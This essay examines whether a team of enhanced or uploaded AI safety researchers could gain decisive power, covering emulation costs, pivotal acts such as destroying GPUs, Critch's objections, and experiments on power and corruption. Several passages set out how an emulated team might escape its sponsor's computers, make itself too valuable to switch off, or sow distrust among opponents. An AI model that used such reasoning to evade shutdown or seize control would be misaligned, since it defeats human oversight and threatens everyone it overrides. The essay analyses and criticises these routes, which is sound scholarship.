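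$120 billion over ten years is $12 billion a year, or about 0.4 per cent of world military spending. Several governments and a few companies could afford that, but a group of safety researchers could not. Whoever paid would expect to choose whom to scan. Mass production might make the microscopes much cheaper. One participant calculated that if the price fell by a fifth each time the number built doubled, the last microscopes would cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first. The project would still be as conspicuous, because someone would have to order and house 600,000 of them.

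Davidad also described a much cheaper option, which would cost about $3 billion and use X-rays from about 300 new beamlines at particle accelerators. That many new beamlines would still be hard to hide. The option would work only if the shape of a neuron reveals enough about the proteins in its membranes, and finding that out would first require a slower scan of samples from every part of the brain.

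Once the scan is finished, its cost gives the sponsor less control over the team, because anybody can copy the resulting file. The need for hardware constrains the team for longer. If a spiking model is detailed enough, one emulated researcher running at human speed needs the equivalent of about 1,000 H100 chips. A member who escaped to rented computers might find that many, but would then think no faster than anyone else. To keep even the eightfold speed-up, all fifty members would need one per cent of the world's AI chips, and very few places could supply that many.

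The owner of those chips would have more power over the team than any employer has over its staff. If human researchers go on strike, their employer has to negotiate, but the operator of an emulation could restore a copy saved before the strike, try a different argument on it, and repeat until one worked. The team's best defence would be the difficulty of its work. The sponsor wants emulated researchers because nobody else can solve alignment, so it could not easily tell whether they had done their best, made an honest mistake or left a flaw on purpose.

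Biologically enhanced researchers would not need such a rich sponsor, and they could resign. But if they left a laboratory, they would have to leave behind its computers and any system they had built there.

### Responding in time

If an emulated team ran 10,000 times faster than a human, a government that took a week to decide what to do about it would give it about 192 years to prepare. The team could use that time only for things that thought can accomplish. It could not build a factory in a week or make a journey any faster, and it would stop if somebody cut the power. The team would therefore need to spread beyond the sponsor's computers, or make itself too valuable to switch off, before anyone became alarmed.

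Governments have also used force against projects they feared. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested Israel's 1981 air raid on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad as a model for stopping a small group from gaining a decisive lead. After the raid, however, Iraq moved its nuclear work to secret sites and expanded it. Following the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large uranium enrichment programme that foreign intelligence agencies had mostly missed.

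According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks that authorities might easily monitor a very large project but would struggle to trace a small one designed from the start to be secret. They might also overlook a project in plain sight, for instance because companies and academics resisted the suggestion that their research was dangerous. Another member of the group noted that a government would find it easier to take over the most successful project than to ban every project, since successful ones hire well-known experts and send them to conferences. Iraq shows that a big programme can stay hidden too, but the state itself hid that programme, and a state that hid an emulation project would still know about it.

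Secrecy and speed are therefore hard to combine. Twenty enhanced people could keep an idea secret, but they would think no faster than the officials looking for them. An emulated team could outpace any official, but it would need a sponsor and a lot of hardware, which would make it harder to hide. Only a large drop in the computing power needed per emulation would give that team both secrecy and speed.

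Rivals could also respond by copying the leader. Bostrom argues that even a rival who could watch the leading project closely might need months to change its approach, and the leader might finish in that time. A participant who took this to mean access to the code asked why the rival couldn't run it too. Another answered that the rival might be slow to realise its own approach was losing, and that the code might be written for different computers. With emulations, the rival would have less to work out, since a stolen file would contain a finished researcher, but it would need similar hardware to run one at the same speed. A halt would make copying much harder, because rivals would lack the chips to run a stolen researcher.

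The team might do better to make others unwilling to act. One participant compared an ambitious AI to the Italian mafia, which runs legitimate businesses, controls part of the police and disrupts cooperation among the rest. The team could likewise encourage its opponents to distrust one another. But such schemes tend to leave traces. Another participant imagined an AI built by a hedge fund to trade, hack and read business documents better than any person. The fund's competitors would notice its profits at once, and an investigation into insider trading would expose the AI before it learned to influence politicians or the public.

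The world's need for the team would protect it better than plotting would. If hostile AI were only months away and the team were the best hope of aligning it, a government might hesitate to switch the team off even if it suspected a plot. Halting AI development would remove most of this leverage, because pausing the team for a few months to investigate would then do little harm. The team would therefore be hardest to stop while AI development continued, which is also when AI would be most likely to overtake the team.

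### When all four premises hold

The four premises are far from independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives a poor estimate of the chance that all of them hold. A halt on AI makes the team more likely to be ahead but less likely to be able to escape control. A working superintelligence that obeyed only the team would give it the technology, command of that technology, and the speed to act before others could respond, all at once.

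An emulated team would most plausibly gain control over others with its sponsor's help. Suppose a government secretly built the emulations during a halt it was supposed to be enforcing, or while AI had stalled. The government would have the chips, the microscopes and an army, and the team would have centuries to think. Other states would learn of the project late and might have nothing to match it. All four premises could then be true of the government and the team together. At first, the government would hold most of the power because it could switch the team off. That might change as officials came to rely on advice they could not check, or if they let the team run the systems that controlled its own hardware.

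Enhanced researchers could do without such a sponsor, but only under narrower conditions. AI development would have to stop for decades, at least in public. The team would have to find, and keep secret, an idea that they could turn into a powerful AI with few experiments and too few computers for inspectors to notice. A halt that policed only the largest data centres would allow this, and the team could do more undetected as chips improved. Inspectors who knew only the methods in use when the halt began might not recognise what the team was building.

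## The team as a pivotal act

Proponents of an enhanced or emulated team want it to end the danger from AI, or at least make survival much more likely. Yudkowsky calls an action on that scale a "pivotal act", and his candidates include enhancing people and uploading them. Anyone who settles the future of AI for everyone has a great deal of power, at least for a moment. Who holds power afterwards depends on what the researchers do with their results.

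### What makes an act pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Effects that distant can't be checked now, so in practice researchers use the term for good events that settle whether humanity survives advanced AI, or that drastically improve its odds.

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term because he expects people to stretch it. Someone claims that a project will help save the world, a critic shows that it probably won't, and the first person replies that it is still relevant. In his example, a funder offers grants for AI safety, but an applicant would rather write about robotic trucks and unemployment because they can be sure of finishing that paper. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an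 AI arms race. Each step may be true, but so many other things affect growth and diplomacy that the paper would make almost no difference to the arms race.

Yudkowsky also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and the dealing goes on until an ace turns up. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. He doesn't say where the line falls between these two cases.

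Enhancement is pivotal in this sense if the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. An expensive method that adds five IQ points, and does not work reliably on people who are already very smart, does not qualify. Embryo selection as clinics now sell it is much closer to the five-point method. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either, nor would proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Arbital also lists as an existential catastrophe a brain scan detailed enough to reveal how the cortex works and let someone quickly build an unaligned AI. A project to emulate a safety researcher could therefore end in either a pivotal act or a catastrophe.

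In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), Raemon, a moderator of the online forum LessWrong, complained that people were using the term for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. One reader replied that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a way of turning the extra years into a lasting solution. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan fits this description quite well. A halt alone would leave the world about where it was when it expired, so their plan is for enhanced researchers to use the time to work on a lasting solution.

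### Fifty researchers at 10,000 to 1

Arbital illustrates the definition with an AI of limited scope. Its makers have stopped it from modelling human minds in much detail, partly so that it cannot learn to manipulate people. It can still build and deploy molecular nanotechnology, machines that work at the scale of single molecules. The makers ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI finds a way to do this without simulating whole brains as tests. Its makers then use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

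Yudkowsky accepts that uploading the researchers would neither save the world nor destroy it. They would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail. He counts the upload as pivotal because, without it, the same fifty people would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, with little time to check their work. As uploads, they could work on the problem for decades or centuries without hurrying. They would also be the only uploads, whereas the paper on truckers would be one small influence among thousands. He thinks the upload could decide whether an eventual superintelligence achieves nearly all of the value it could, or almost none.

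An act can therefore be pivotal and still end in failure, if it improved the odds enough. This is coherent, but whether an act qualifies then depends on an estimate that nobody can check in advance. Creating fifty uploads would be pivotal if they raised the chance of solving alignment from 10 per cent to 90, but not if the problem were so hard that they raised it only from 1 per cent to 2, however fast they ran. The assumption of an equal-speed race is also dated, because AI now speeds up ordinary researchers too. A team running at 10,000 times human speed would still be far ahead of them, but one limited to an eightfold speed-up might not be.

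Yudkowsky says very little about the people who operate the AI in his example. If nobody else has molecular nanotechnology, the operators can probably make weapons that no army could resist, which would give them a decisive strategic advantage before they upload anyone. The fifty researchers would at first depend on the operators and run on hardware that the operators' AI had built. The example works only if the operators use their power to give the researchers more time.

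It also stops before the researchers have finished. If they succeed, they might publish the solution, build a superintelligence themselves, or try to stop everyone else from building one.

### Publishing a solution

If the team published its alignment method, it would gain a great reputation but no power to make anyone do anything. Developers would learn how to align a superintelligence and decide for themselves whether to use the method. Whoever had enough chips to use it would gain the most power. A government or company with a superintelligence that reliably obeyed it might then come to dominate everyone who lacked one, including the team.

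Publishing the method also does nothing about a developer who ignores it or finds it too expensive. A reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* wrote that "the biggest gap in many AI plans" is what to do with a powerful aligned AI, or how to make sure nobody builds an unaligned one.

How much this gap matters depends on whether many aligned AIs could hold off a hostile one. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) consider that a hostile AI might work its way into society's systems before striking, or attack almost at once through existing weaknesses. They propose strengthening cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and protection against engineered diseases, alongside safety and policy measures for AI itself. If such defences worked, the many people who used the team's method could protect those who didn't, and nobody would need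 to control every developer.

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* reaches a gloomier conclusion by asking why a pivotal act would be needed. The argument for one assumes that attack is easier than defence, and that superior intelligence counts for more than superior resources. If neither were true, and the leading AI systems were always close in ability, the argument would not hold as stated. The author thinks both assumptions are probably correct. They seem more plausible for some weapons than for others. The owners of a computer network can repair or disconnect it, but a vaccine against a new disease takes months to make and distribute, and by then the disease may have spread everywhere.

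### Building a superintelligence

If the team built a superintelligence that obeyed the team, its members would have power over everyone the system could defeat or outwit, which might be everyone. If the system obeyed the team's sponsor instead, the sponsor would have that power, including over the researchers. The team could also build what writers on alignment call a sovereign AI, which pursues the aims its makers gave it and takes no further orders, even from them. The researchers' only power would then be to choose its aims before launch, and everyone else would have to live with that choice.

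The team might try to share the power by making the AI serve all of humanity. Yudkowsky once proposed an AI that would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Its designers would still have to decide how to combine the wishes of billions of people who disagree. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (Cederborg, 2024) describes how one published version of the proposal gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the more harm they want to do, the more influence they get. Nobody noticed this for many years, although the version was fairly prominent, so a well-meaning team could have built it.

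Cederborg also doubts that people who are good at making an AI pursue a chosen aim will be good at seeing what is wrong with the aim. He compares the two skills to putting a man on the moon and predicting how the moon programme would affect society. Even if enhancement improved both skills, the best judge of aims in a small enhanced group might be worse than the best among billions of ordinary people. This is a good reason for a team to show its intended aims to outsiders before it builds anything.

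Cederborg then imagines an enhanced team that a limited AI has uploaded and freed from all outside competition. The team has been improving its enhancement method by trying each new version on a quarter of its members. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign AI or to take away a member's vote. The team already has a design in which nobody has found a serious fault, and it plans to study it for a long time. But the members with the newest enhancement realise that it has changed what they care about. If the others find out, they may take away those members' votes. The newly enhanced members, who are the cleverest in the group, now have a reason to press for an early launch, while they can still influence the details. He calls this internal time pressure.

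He admits that the story needs many things to go a particular way. In his simpler version, ordinary voters control the limited AI and need a two-thirds majority to launch. A faction that has the votes but is losing supporters every year may prefer to launch now. This version is more convincing because it needs no hidden change of values, and legislatures behave in much the same way when an election is near. A team that has escaped its outside rivals may therefore still hurry. It may also split, and most of its power would then go to whichever faction controlled the launch.

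### Stopping everyone else

The team could also decline to build a superintelligence and stop everyone else from building one. This would require the most direct power over other people, because it would work only if those who disagreed had to comply. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. A reader of *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* pointed out that doing this once would achieve little, because people would make more chips. The destruction would have to continue, and somebody would have to deal with the angry owners and their governments.

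Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, prefers a version that uses emulations. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests running thousands of very fast copies of "your best thinkers", who would monitor AI progress around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happened. He describes this as more surgical than mass destruction of property.

Having the copies follow all AI progress and step in when needed would certainly do less damage, but it would need at least as much power. To follow all progress, the copies would have to see inside every serious laboratory, including secret military ones. To step in, they would have to be able to overrule the governments that owned those laboratories. In effect, the world would have an unelected police force of a few people and their copies, which most governments would regard as an invasion.

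*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists loss of control over AI, misuse of AI, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in among the main sources of catastrophe. A team that imposed a stop by itself would make loss of control less likely, but it might start a war between great powers or become an authority that nobody could ever remove. If governments agreed on the stop and hired the team to advise their inspectors, most of the power would belong to the governments, which could dismiss the team.

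### Whether every route ends in control

In *Pivotal Acts might Not Be What You Think they are* (2023), Johannes C. Mayer argues that a pivotal act does not require anyone to take over the world at the start, but that every pivotal act he knows of ends in "some powerful controlling structure". He says that preventing a misaligned superintelligence requires constraining the world so that none can arise, which takes a lot of control. He thinks people who prefer regulation overlook that successful regulation would also need a powerful regulator.

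His main example is a person who knows how to upload herself, run a million times faster, copy herself and edit her own brain. She could probably take enough control to deal with every threat to humanity's existence, or solve alignment. Either way, he expects some entity to end up with a great deal of control, whether the upload or an aligned AI.

Mayer then offers a partial exception. Suppose someone wrote an article that spread widely and was so clear that everyone who read it understood alignment too well to build a misaligned AI by accident. Nobody would be in charge, and he says control would be spread across the readers' brains. But if the controlling structure can consist of what millions of people understand, the claim is almost true by definition, since there must be some explanation whenever nobody builds a dangerous thing. We then can't learn from the claim whether anyone holds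 power over anyone else.

The claim is more interesting, and more doubtful, if it means there must be a central controller. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined and nearly all production stopped, although no authority could have overpowered the large states. The treaty had trade penalties, and industry found substitutes. In 2018, scientists discovered that somebody was secretly making one of the banned chemicals again. They later traced much of the pollution to eastern China, and emissions fell within a few years.

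The ozone layer could survive a few years of cheating, but a single misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Mayer's claim is strongest if one failure is fatal, because then only very thorough control could be enough. If the world could survive a few failures, ordinary treaties and widespread good practice might be enough. Whether publication would be enough depends on the same disputed question about attack and defence.

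The claim fits some of the team's options better than others. Stopping everyone else requires a controller by definition. A sovereign superintelligence would be one, though it might enforce only a few background rules. Publishing the method need not produce a controller, but it leaves the most room for a careless developer. It would be pivotal only if developers used the method, which the team could not guarantee. In general, options that are more certain to end the danger require somebody to hold more power.

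Mayer's readers asked whether an uploaded person could handle the situation well. One did not trust an arbitrary upload to be wise enough, even one chosen from LessWrong's own readers. Mayer agreed, and said there were fewer than ten people he would be confident in uploading, which had seemed so obvious to him that he forgot to put it in the article. He added that the person would also have to resist going insane, because someone running so much faster than everybody else would be very lonely. If fewer than ten people are suitable, Yudkowsky's team of fifty would have to consist mostly of copies.

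### What the intention does to an institution

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. His *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) considers a lab that plans to use its advanced AI to shut down every other project by force. The lab might hack competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, run media campaigns to get them closed, or threaten them.

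Such a laboratory would need staff who accept being hostile to the rest of the world. Critch expects other institutions to notice this and stop cooperating. As the laboratory grew and people came and went, the staff's sense of "us against the world" would weaken, and colleagues with more conventional opinions would start to look like potential traitors. If the laboratory obtained a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

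Former employees would also tell competitors about the plan. The competitors would then fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and would have a stronger reason to build powerful AI first. In his second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that the head of the laboratory would have to worry about the staff, since people willing to break into another company for the greater good might one day walk out with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their employer.

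A reader objected that the laboratory's intentions hardly matter, because once the laboratory has an aligned AI, it can ask the AI whether a forceful act is wise. The objection may be right about the final decision, but the distrust and racing that Critch describes would happen in the years before the AI existed.

Critch accepts that if the world lets careless projects continue, one of them will probably cause a disaster, but he denies that the first group with a safe AI must therefore stop the others itself. Well before that point, the group could show its early results to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, which burn out electronics, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to use them.

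Some of Critch's readers thought he had too much faith in outsiders. One wrote that calling something the UN's job does not help if you have no way to make the UN care. This was a fair reply in April 2022, when few governments took the danger seriously. But by 2025 Yudkowsky himself, with Soares, was asking governments to stop AI development together, which is closer to Critch's approach than to a laboratory destroying other people's chips.

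### A pivotal process

Critch still wants the world to change direction, but through what he calls a pivotal process, which involves many actors instead of one. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. He thinks the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because it would alarm fewer people. He doesn't claim that humanity will manage the coordination.

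In a reply below the essay, Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the "world global dictatorship" that operated the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. He wrote that "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague", and that he would not accept that Critch had a less frightening proposal until he had seen a less vague one.

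He is right about the immune system, because somebody has to decide what counts as a rogue AI, and every false alarm would destroy innocent people's equipment. A reader with a background in secure hardware asked in the same discussion what the system would do if it were in the United States and a suspicious computer were in China or Russia. Another pointed out that the detectors would need constant updates to recognise new kinds of AI, and that every update would give a clever AI another chance to corrupt them.

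Despite this reply, who builds the system can still matter. Yudkowsky assumes a dictatorship, whereas Critch imagines several states that each control a part. The states might collude, but if one of them wanted to misuse the emitters, the others could at least refuse to help. The system could still be frightening under shared control, but much less so than under a single owner.

Bensinger objects that an action can be unlikely to cause a disaster and still be likely to be followed by one. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. If an unsafe AI is only a few years away, every extra committee may slow the most careful project while careless ones carry on. This is a serious objection to a process that binds only careful people, but it has much less force against a halt that binds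 everyone.

The disagreement is partly about how to make complicated systems safe. In the comments on Raemon's post, one reader argued that heroic acts are mostly not the way. He conceded that a commando unit could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but said that nuclear power stations get most of their safety from many layers of protection that stop a fault from spreading. He also challenged others to name any pivotal acts from the last three billion years. A defender of the idea answered that advanced AI is a new kind of event, and that people can't use a rule drawn from other complex systems to recognize an exception to it. That is true, but it doesn't show that advanced AI is an exception. However, engineers learned to add many of those layers from earlier accidents, and nobody could learn from a first serious accident with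 a superintelligence if it killed everyone.

### A team that only does research

Most of Critch's criticism would not apply to a team that planned to publish its work. Such a team would not need to recruit people willing to sabotage competitors, and it would rely on others to act on its findings, as he recommends. An emulated team would also avoid much of the trouble he expects from staff turnover, because its members could not easily leave for a rival.

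Competitors would still have to take the team's intentions on trust. Outsiders could not tell whether fifty people thinking 10,000 times faster than anyone else were writing a proof or planning a coup. A foreign government might treat the project as a weapon in either case and hurry to build its own. The team could reduce this fear by publishing partial results as it went, which would show what it was working on and leave it with fewer secrets. But it would have to withhold results that also helped people build dangerous AI, and competitors could not tell what else it was withholding.

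Yudkowsky's complaint about vagueness also applies to the team. "Upload some good researchers and let them think" sounds much gentler than "burn all GPUs", largely because it leaves out how the thinking would affect the world, including who would receive the solution and what would happen to those who refused to use it. Bensinger's police force of copies is one way to complete the plan, and it is about as frightening as burning the GPUs.

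A reader of Critch's first essay described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which an unlimited amount of either would make the other unnecessary. Realistic plans need some of each. Proponents of uploading hope that enough technical ability will make up for weak politics. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan relies on politics from the start, because it needs a worldwide halt before their enhanced researchers can grow up. If governments could agree on that halt and enforce it for decades, they could probably also agree to require the team's solution once it existed, so the team would not have to force it on anyone.

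Without such an agreement, a team that set out only to do research might not stop there. Suppose it published a sound method and a large developer ignored it. An unused solution is not a pivotal act by Yudkowsky's definition, because it has not made a large difference. Members who had joined to perform a pivotal act would know they had not yet done so, and they might be the only people able to build a safe superintelligence first or shut the developer down.

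## Whether good intentions would limit the power

A team that could force its solution on an unwilling developer might choose not to because its members are decent people. Proponents rely on this to some extent, since they want to choose the members partly for their character. Good character could limit how much power the team has, what it does with that power, or how long it keeps it, and each of these claims needs a separate argument.

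### The kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit builds a theory of freedom around the case of a slave with a kind owner, who never beats the slave or even gives an unwelcome order. Pettit rejects the view that only actual interference takes away freedom, because it would make this slave as free as anyone. The owner could still interfere at any time, on a whim and without penalty, so the slave does everything with the owner's permission. Pettit calls this domination, meaning that one party can interfere in another's choices and nothing forces it to take the other's interests and opinions into account.

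Domination affects how people behave even when the master does nothing. A sensible slave watches the master's moods, flatters him, and doesn't ask for things that might annoy him. Governments that knew the team could overrule them might behave the same way. A finance minister might drop a planned tax on computing in case the team objected, even if the team had never mentioned the tax.

By Pettit's standard, only a check that other people control would reduce the team's power, so kindness does not reduce it. Kindness may increase that power, because people hand over authority more readily to those they trust. A ministry, for example, would be more willing to let the researchers run its computers if it trusted their intentions.

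Pettit's critics reply that people should care about what is likely to happen to them. The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than all his neighbours. He could easily rule them, but he dislikes the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours lose hardly any freedom, because the giant is so unlikely to interfere. On this view, the team's intentions matter a great deal. Someone who expects an unaligned superintelligence to kill everyone could add that a few years under the power of well-meaning researchers would be well worth accepting in order to survive. Pettit's theory allows for this, since domination can be bad without being worse than death.

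But the giant's neighbours know him well, and they would see him coming down the hill if he changed his mind. Outsiders would know much less about what fifty emulated researchers wanted, and the researchers might be better than any examiner at guessing which answers would sound reassuring. So even people who care only about outcomes need good evidence that the team means well and will continue to.

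### Human motives to begin with

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned" and think they are a better starting point than AI. Enhanced researchers would have essentially the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive today share the basic helpful motives of the rest of us. An AI trained to sound human might have very different drives. The researchers also wouldn't have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger.

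That leaves the ordinary problem of getting a group of people to do their appointed job. Yudkowsky and Soares expect their three conditions (visible altruism, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution) to make this manageable.

This argument is convincing as a comparison with AI, but dictators have had human brains and emotions too, so it doesn't show that the team would be safe for everyone else. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom doubts that human nature is a good template, because people are often not very nice. He also points out that copying someone's values may take a more faithful emulation than copying their ability to do a job. A rushed project might therefore produce a competent mathematician who lacked the original's scruples, and the sponsor might not notice, because it would mostly be testing the mathematics.

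Requiring visible altruism rules out choosing team members as embryos, because an embryo has no record of behaviour. A project that enhanced embryos could identify the altruists only after they grew up. An adult's long record of generosity is good evidence of altruism if it began before anyone had heard of the project, because once the project is public, ambitious people have a reason to become conspicuously generous.

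In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare choosing the first upload to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. They want a volunteer aged between 21 and 65 who is a competent researcher, dislikes conflict and has been happy for a long time. On a standard list of ten human values, the candidate should care a lot about benevolence and the welfare of all people, and little about power. They advise against a popular vote and suggest a training period that lets the project get to know the candidates and gives them time to withdraw.

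They would also exclude everyone who works on the project, along with their relatives, to avoid pressure to volunteer. This is sensible but would be awkward for a safety team, because many of the researchers most committed to the plan would presumably be working on it. The list of values is a bigger weakness, because a clever person who wanted power would know which answers to give.

Slow enhancement presumably gives observers time to notice if someone is changing for the worse. That could work for biological enhancement in adults, if a method existed. It is harder with emulations. If a sponsor watched an emulated researcher for a year before allowing further changes, the researcher would have lived through 10,000 years at the highest speed-up proponents discuss. The sponsor could run the emulation at normal speed during the trial, but would then give up most of the lead it had paid for.

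### Experiments on power

Even a well-chosen person might change after gaining power. Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is hard to test by looking at politicians, because corrupt people may be keener to enter politics. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving power to people at random.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In their first experiment, they recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided how to split money with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. A leader with one follower could leave the payments alone (220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower), give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them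 150 points and cost their followers 180 in total. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader took extra money at the group's expense.

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent said the leader should take extra. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. Partway through, 72 of them received two more followers and later the fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking extra, 47 per cent of those with less power never took extra in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. Leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality test took less at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. That effect was strongest in leaders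 with high testosterone.

Some of this may be ordinary temptation. When a leader took 50 points from three followers, each follower lost only 20 points, whereas a single follower would have lost 60. The fourth option also tripled the possible gain. In the second experiment, the estimated chance that a high-power leader took extra in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 per cent when followers were added, and then to 39 per cent when the more lucrative option was added. If the leaders took more mainly because there was more to take, the finding is less interesting as psychology, but not much more reassuring, because people with more power usually do have more to take.

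Other work suggests that people who care strongly about being good might resist the corrupting effects of power. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, measured moral identity, or how central being a good person is to someone's self-image. Besides surveying working adults, they ran an experiment in which students wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool, and everyone would lose if the group took too many. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. Feeling powerful seemed to make students with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of the decision.

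This is the result Yudkowsky and Soares would hope for, but the students only remembered having power. In *Interpersonal Power* (2013), Sturm and Antonakis complained that researchers had neglected how actual power changes people when their own gain conflicts with the common good. Antonakis also worked on the Swiss experiments, in which leaders had actual power and honesty did not protect them. But honesty and moral identity are different traits, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

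Later experiments partly support the Swiss results. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used a similar design and found that leaders with more followers showed less principled moral reasoning. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment by Mead et al. (2018), who told each of 206 people that they had the best leadership score. Half then became "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards. Mead et al. found that the position increased feelings of entitlement among people with high testosterone.

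Neither experiment exactly repeats the Swiss ones, and related findings have held up poorly in replications. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that holding an expansive "power pose" raised testosterone and willingness to take risks. A 2015 replication with 200 people found neither effect. The testosterone results in particular need more replication before anyone uses them to choose a team.

The team's situation would also be very different from the laboratory. The Swiss leaders were mostly about 21, and nobody had chosen them for their altruism. They had power over a few strangers for one session and could only use it to divide modest sums of money. Safety researchers are probably more likely to misuse power for a cause than for money, and none of these experiments tested misuse for a cause. The experiments do give a reason to distrust interviews, since the Swiss leaders said what a responsible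 leader should do, but most of them did something else at least once when they had more power.

### Why a group might hold back

Bostrom gives several reasons why a human group with a decisive advantage might not use it. Wu quotes his list as "bounded utility functions, non-maximizing decision rules, confusion and uncertainty, and coordination problems". That is, people want only so much, follow rules that stop them from pressing every advantage, are unsure whether they would win, and have trouble acting together. Bostrom expects these to restrain an AI much less. Enhanced and emulated people fall somewhere between ordinary humans and AI in this respect.

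People with limited ambitions tend to avoid large gambles. As Dialogue Review explains, humans are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A second fortune is worth less to most people than the one they already have. A participant in Grace's reading group thought that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of world supremacy and destruction.

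A team with a comfortable future to lose may be too cautious to seize control. Greater intelligence need not make anyone greedier, so this caution could survive enhancement. But it restrains the team only while that future seems secure. Suppose the team believes that everyone has a 90 per cent chance of dying if it does nothing, and a 50 per cent chance if it seizes control. A cautious team would then seize control, because doing nothing would be riskier.

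Enhanced researchers might also keep their rules against killing, lying and stealing, if enhancement didn't change their values. One reason to keep such rules is that people can talk themselves into doing wrong, so someone who thinks of a brilliant argument for a coup has good reason to suspect it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for researchers who would notice when they were rationalising, and such people might see through the argument sooner. But a researcher who had been right about nearly everything for years would have less reason to distrust her own conclusions, and might start treating the rules as advice for less reliable people.

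Enhancement would reduce uncertainty most directly, because its purpose is to improve judgement. In 1946 nobody could be sure that American bombs would be enough to defeat the Soviet Union. If a team could predict whether an attack on its rivals' computers would work, it would have one less reason to hold back. It would still have to guess how governments and crowds would react, which is much harder to foresee.

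Whether a team disagrees internally depends more on whether its members are copies of one another than on how intelligent they are. Twenty enhanced individuals would still argue, and any of them could warn outsiders. Wu says that large organisations waste effort because their members pursue their own interests and sometimes cover for one another, whereas all the parts of an AI could share its goals. Emulations copied from one person would be closer to the AI in this respect. A project that filled its team with such copies would remove the colleagues most likely to object.

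### The altruist's reason to take control

Good intentions can also push a team towards taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if humanity doesn't stop frontier AI development, "everyone is dead". They accept that a team of supergeniuses raises ethical problems, but say that these have to be weighed against letting superintelligence kill us all. They argue that governments should halt development, and don't suggest that the team should seize power. But a member who believed them and then saw the halt collapse could conclude that overriding a few governments would save billions of people, including those whose rights she violated.

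Choosing altruists makes this more likely in one respect. A selfish researcher might be content with a large salary and leave politics alone, but one chosen for how much she cares about other people's lives would find it much harder to do nothing. Critch's worry about laboratories that plan forceful acts applies here even without a plan, because the members could separately reach the same conclusion when the danger became urgent.

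The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) makes a more general argument for tyranny. He observes that nearly every technology that is more potent for good is also more potent for harm. If technology continues to advance in this way, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. Someone has to prevent that, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so without watching everybody.

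The prediction that one person will eventually be able to destroy everything is too simple, because defences improve as well. It is also a problem for any ruler who relies on it, because if one person can destroy everything, the members of the ruling team are especially dangerous. They have the best technology, and nobody is watching them.

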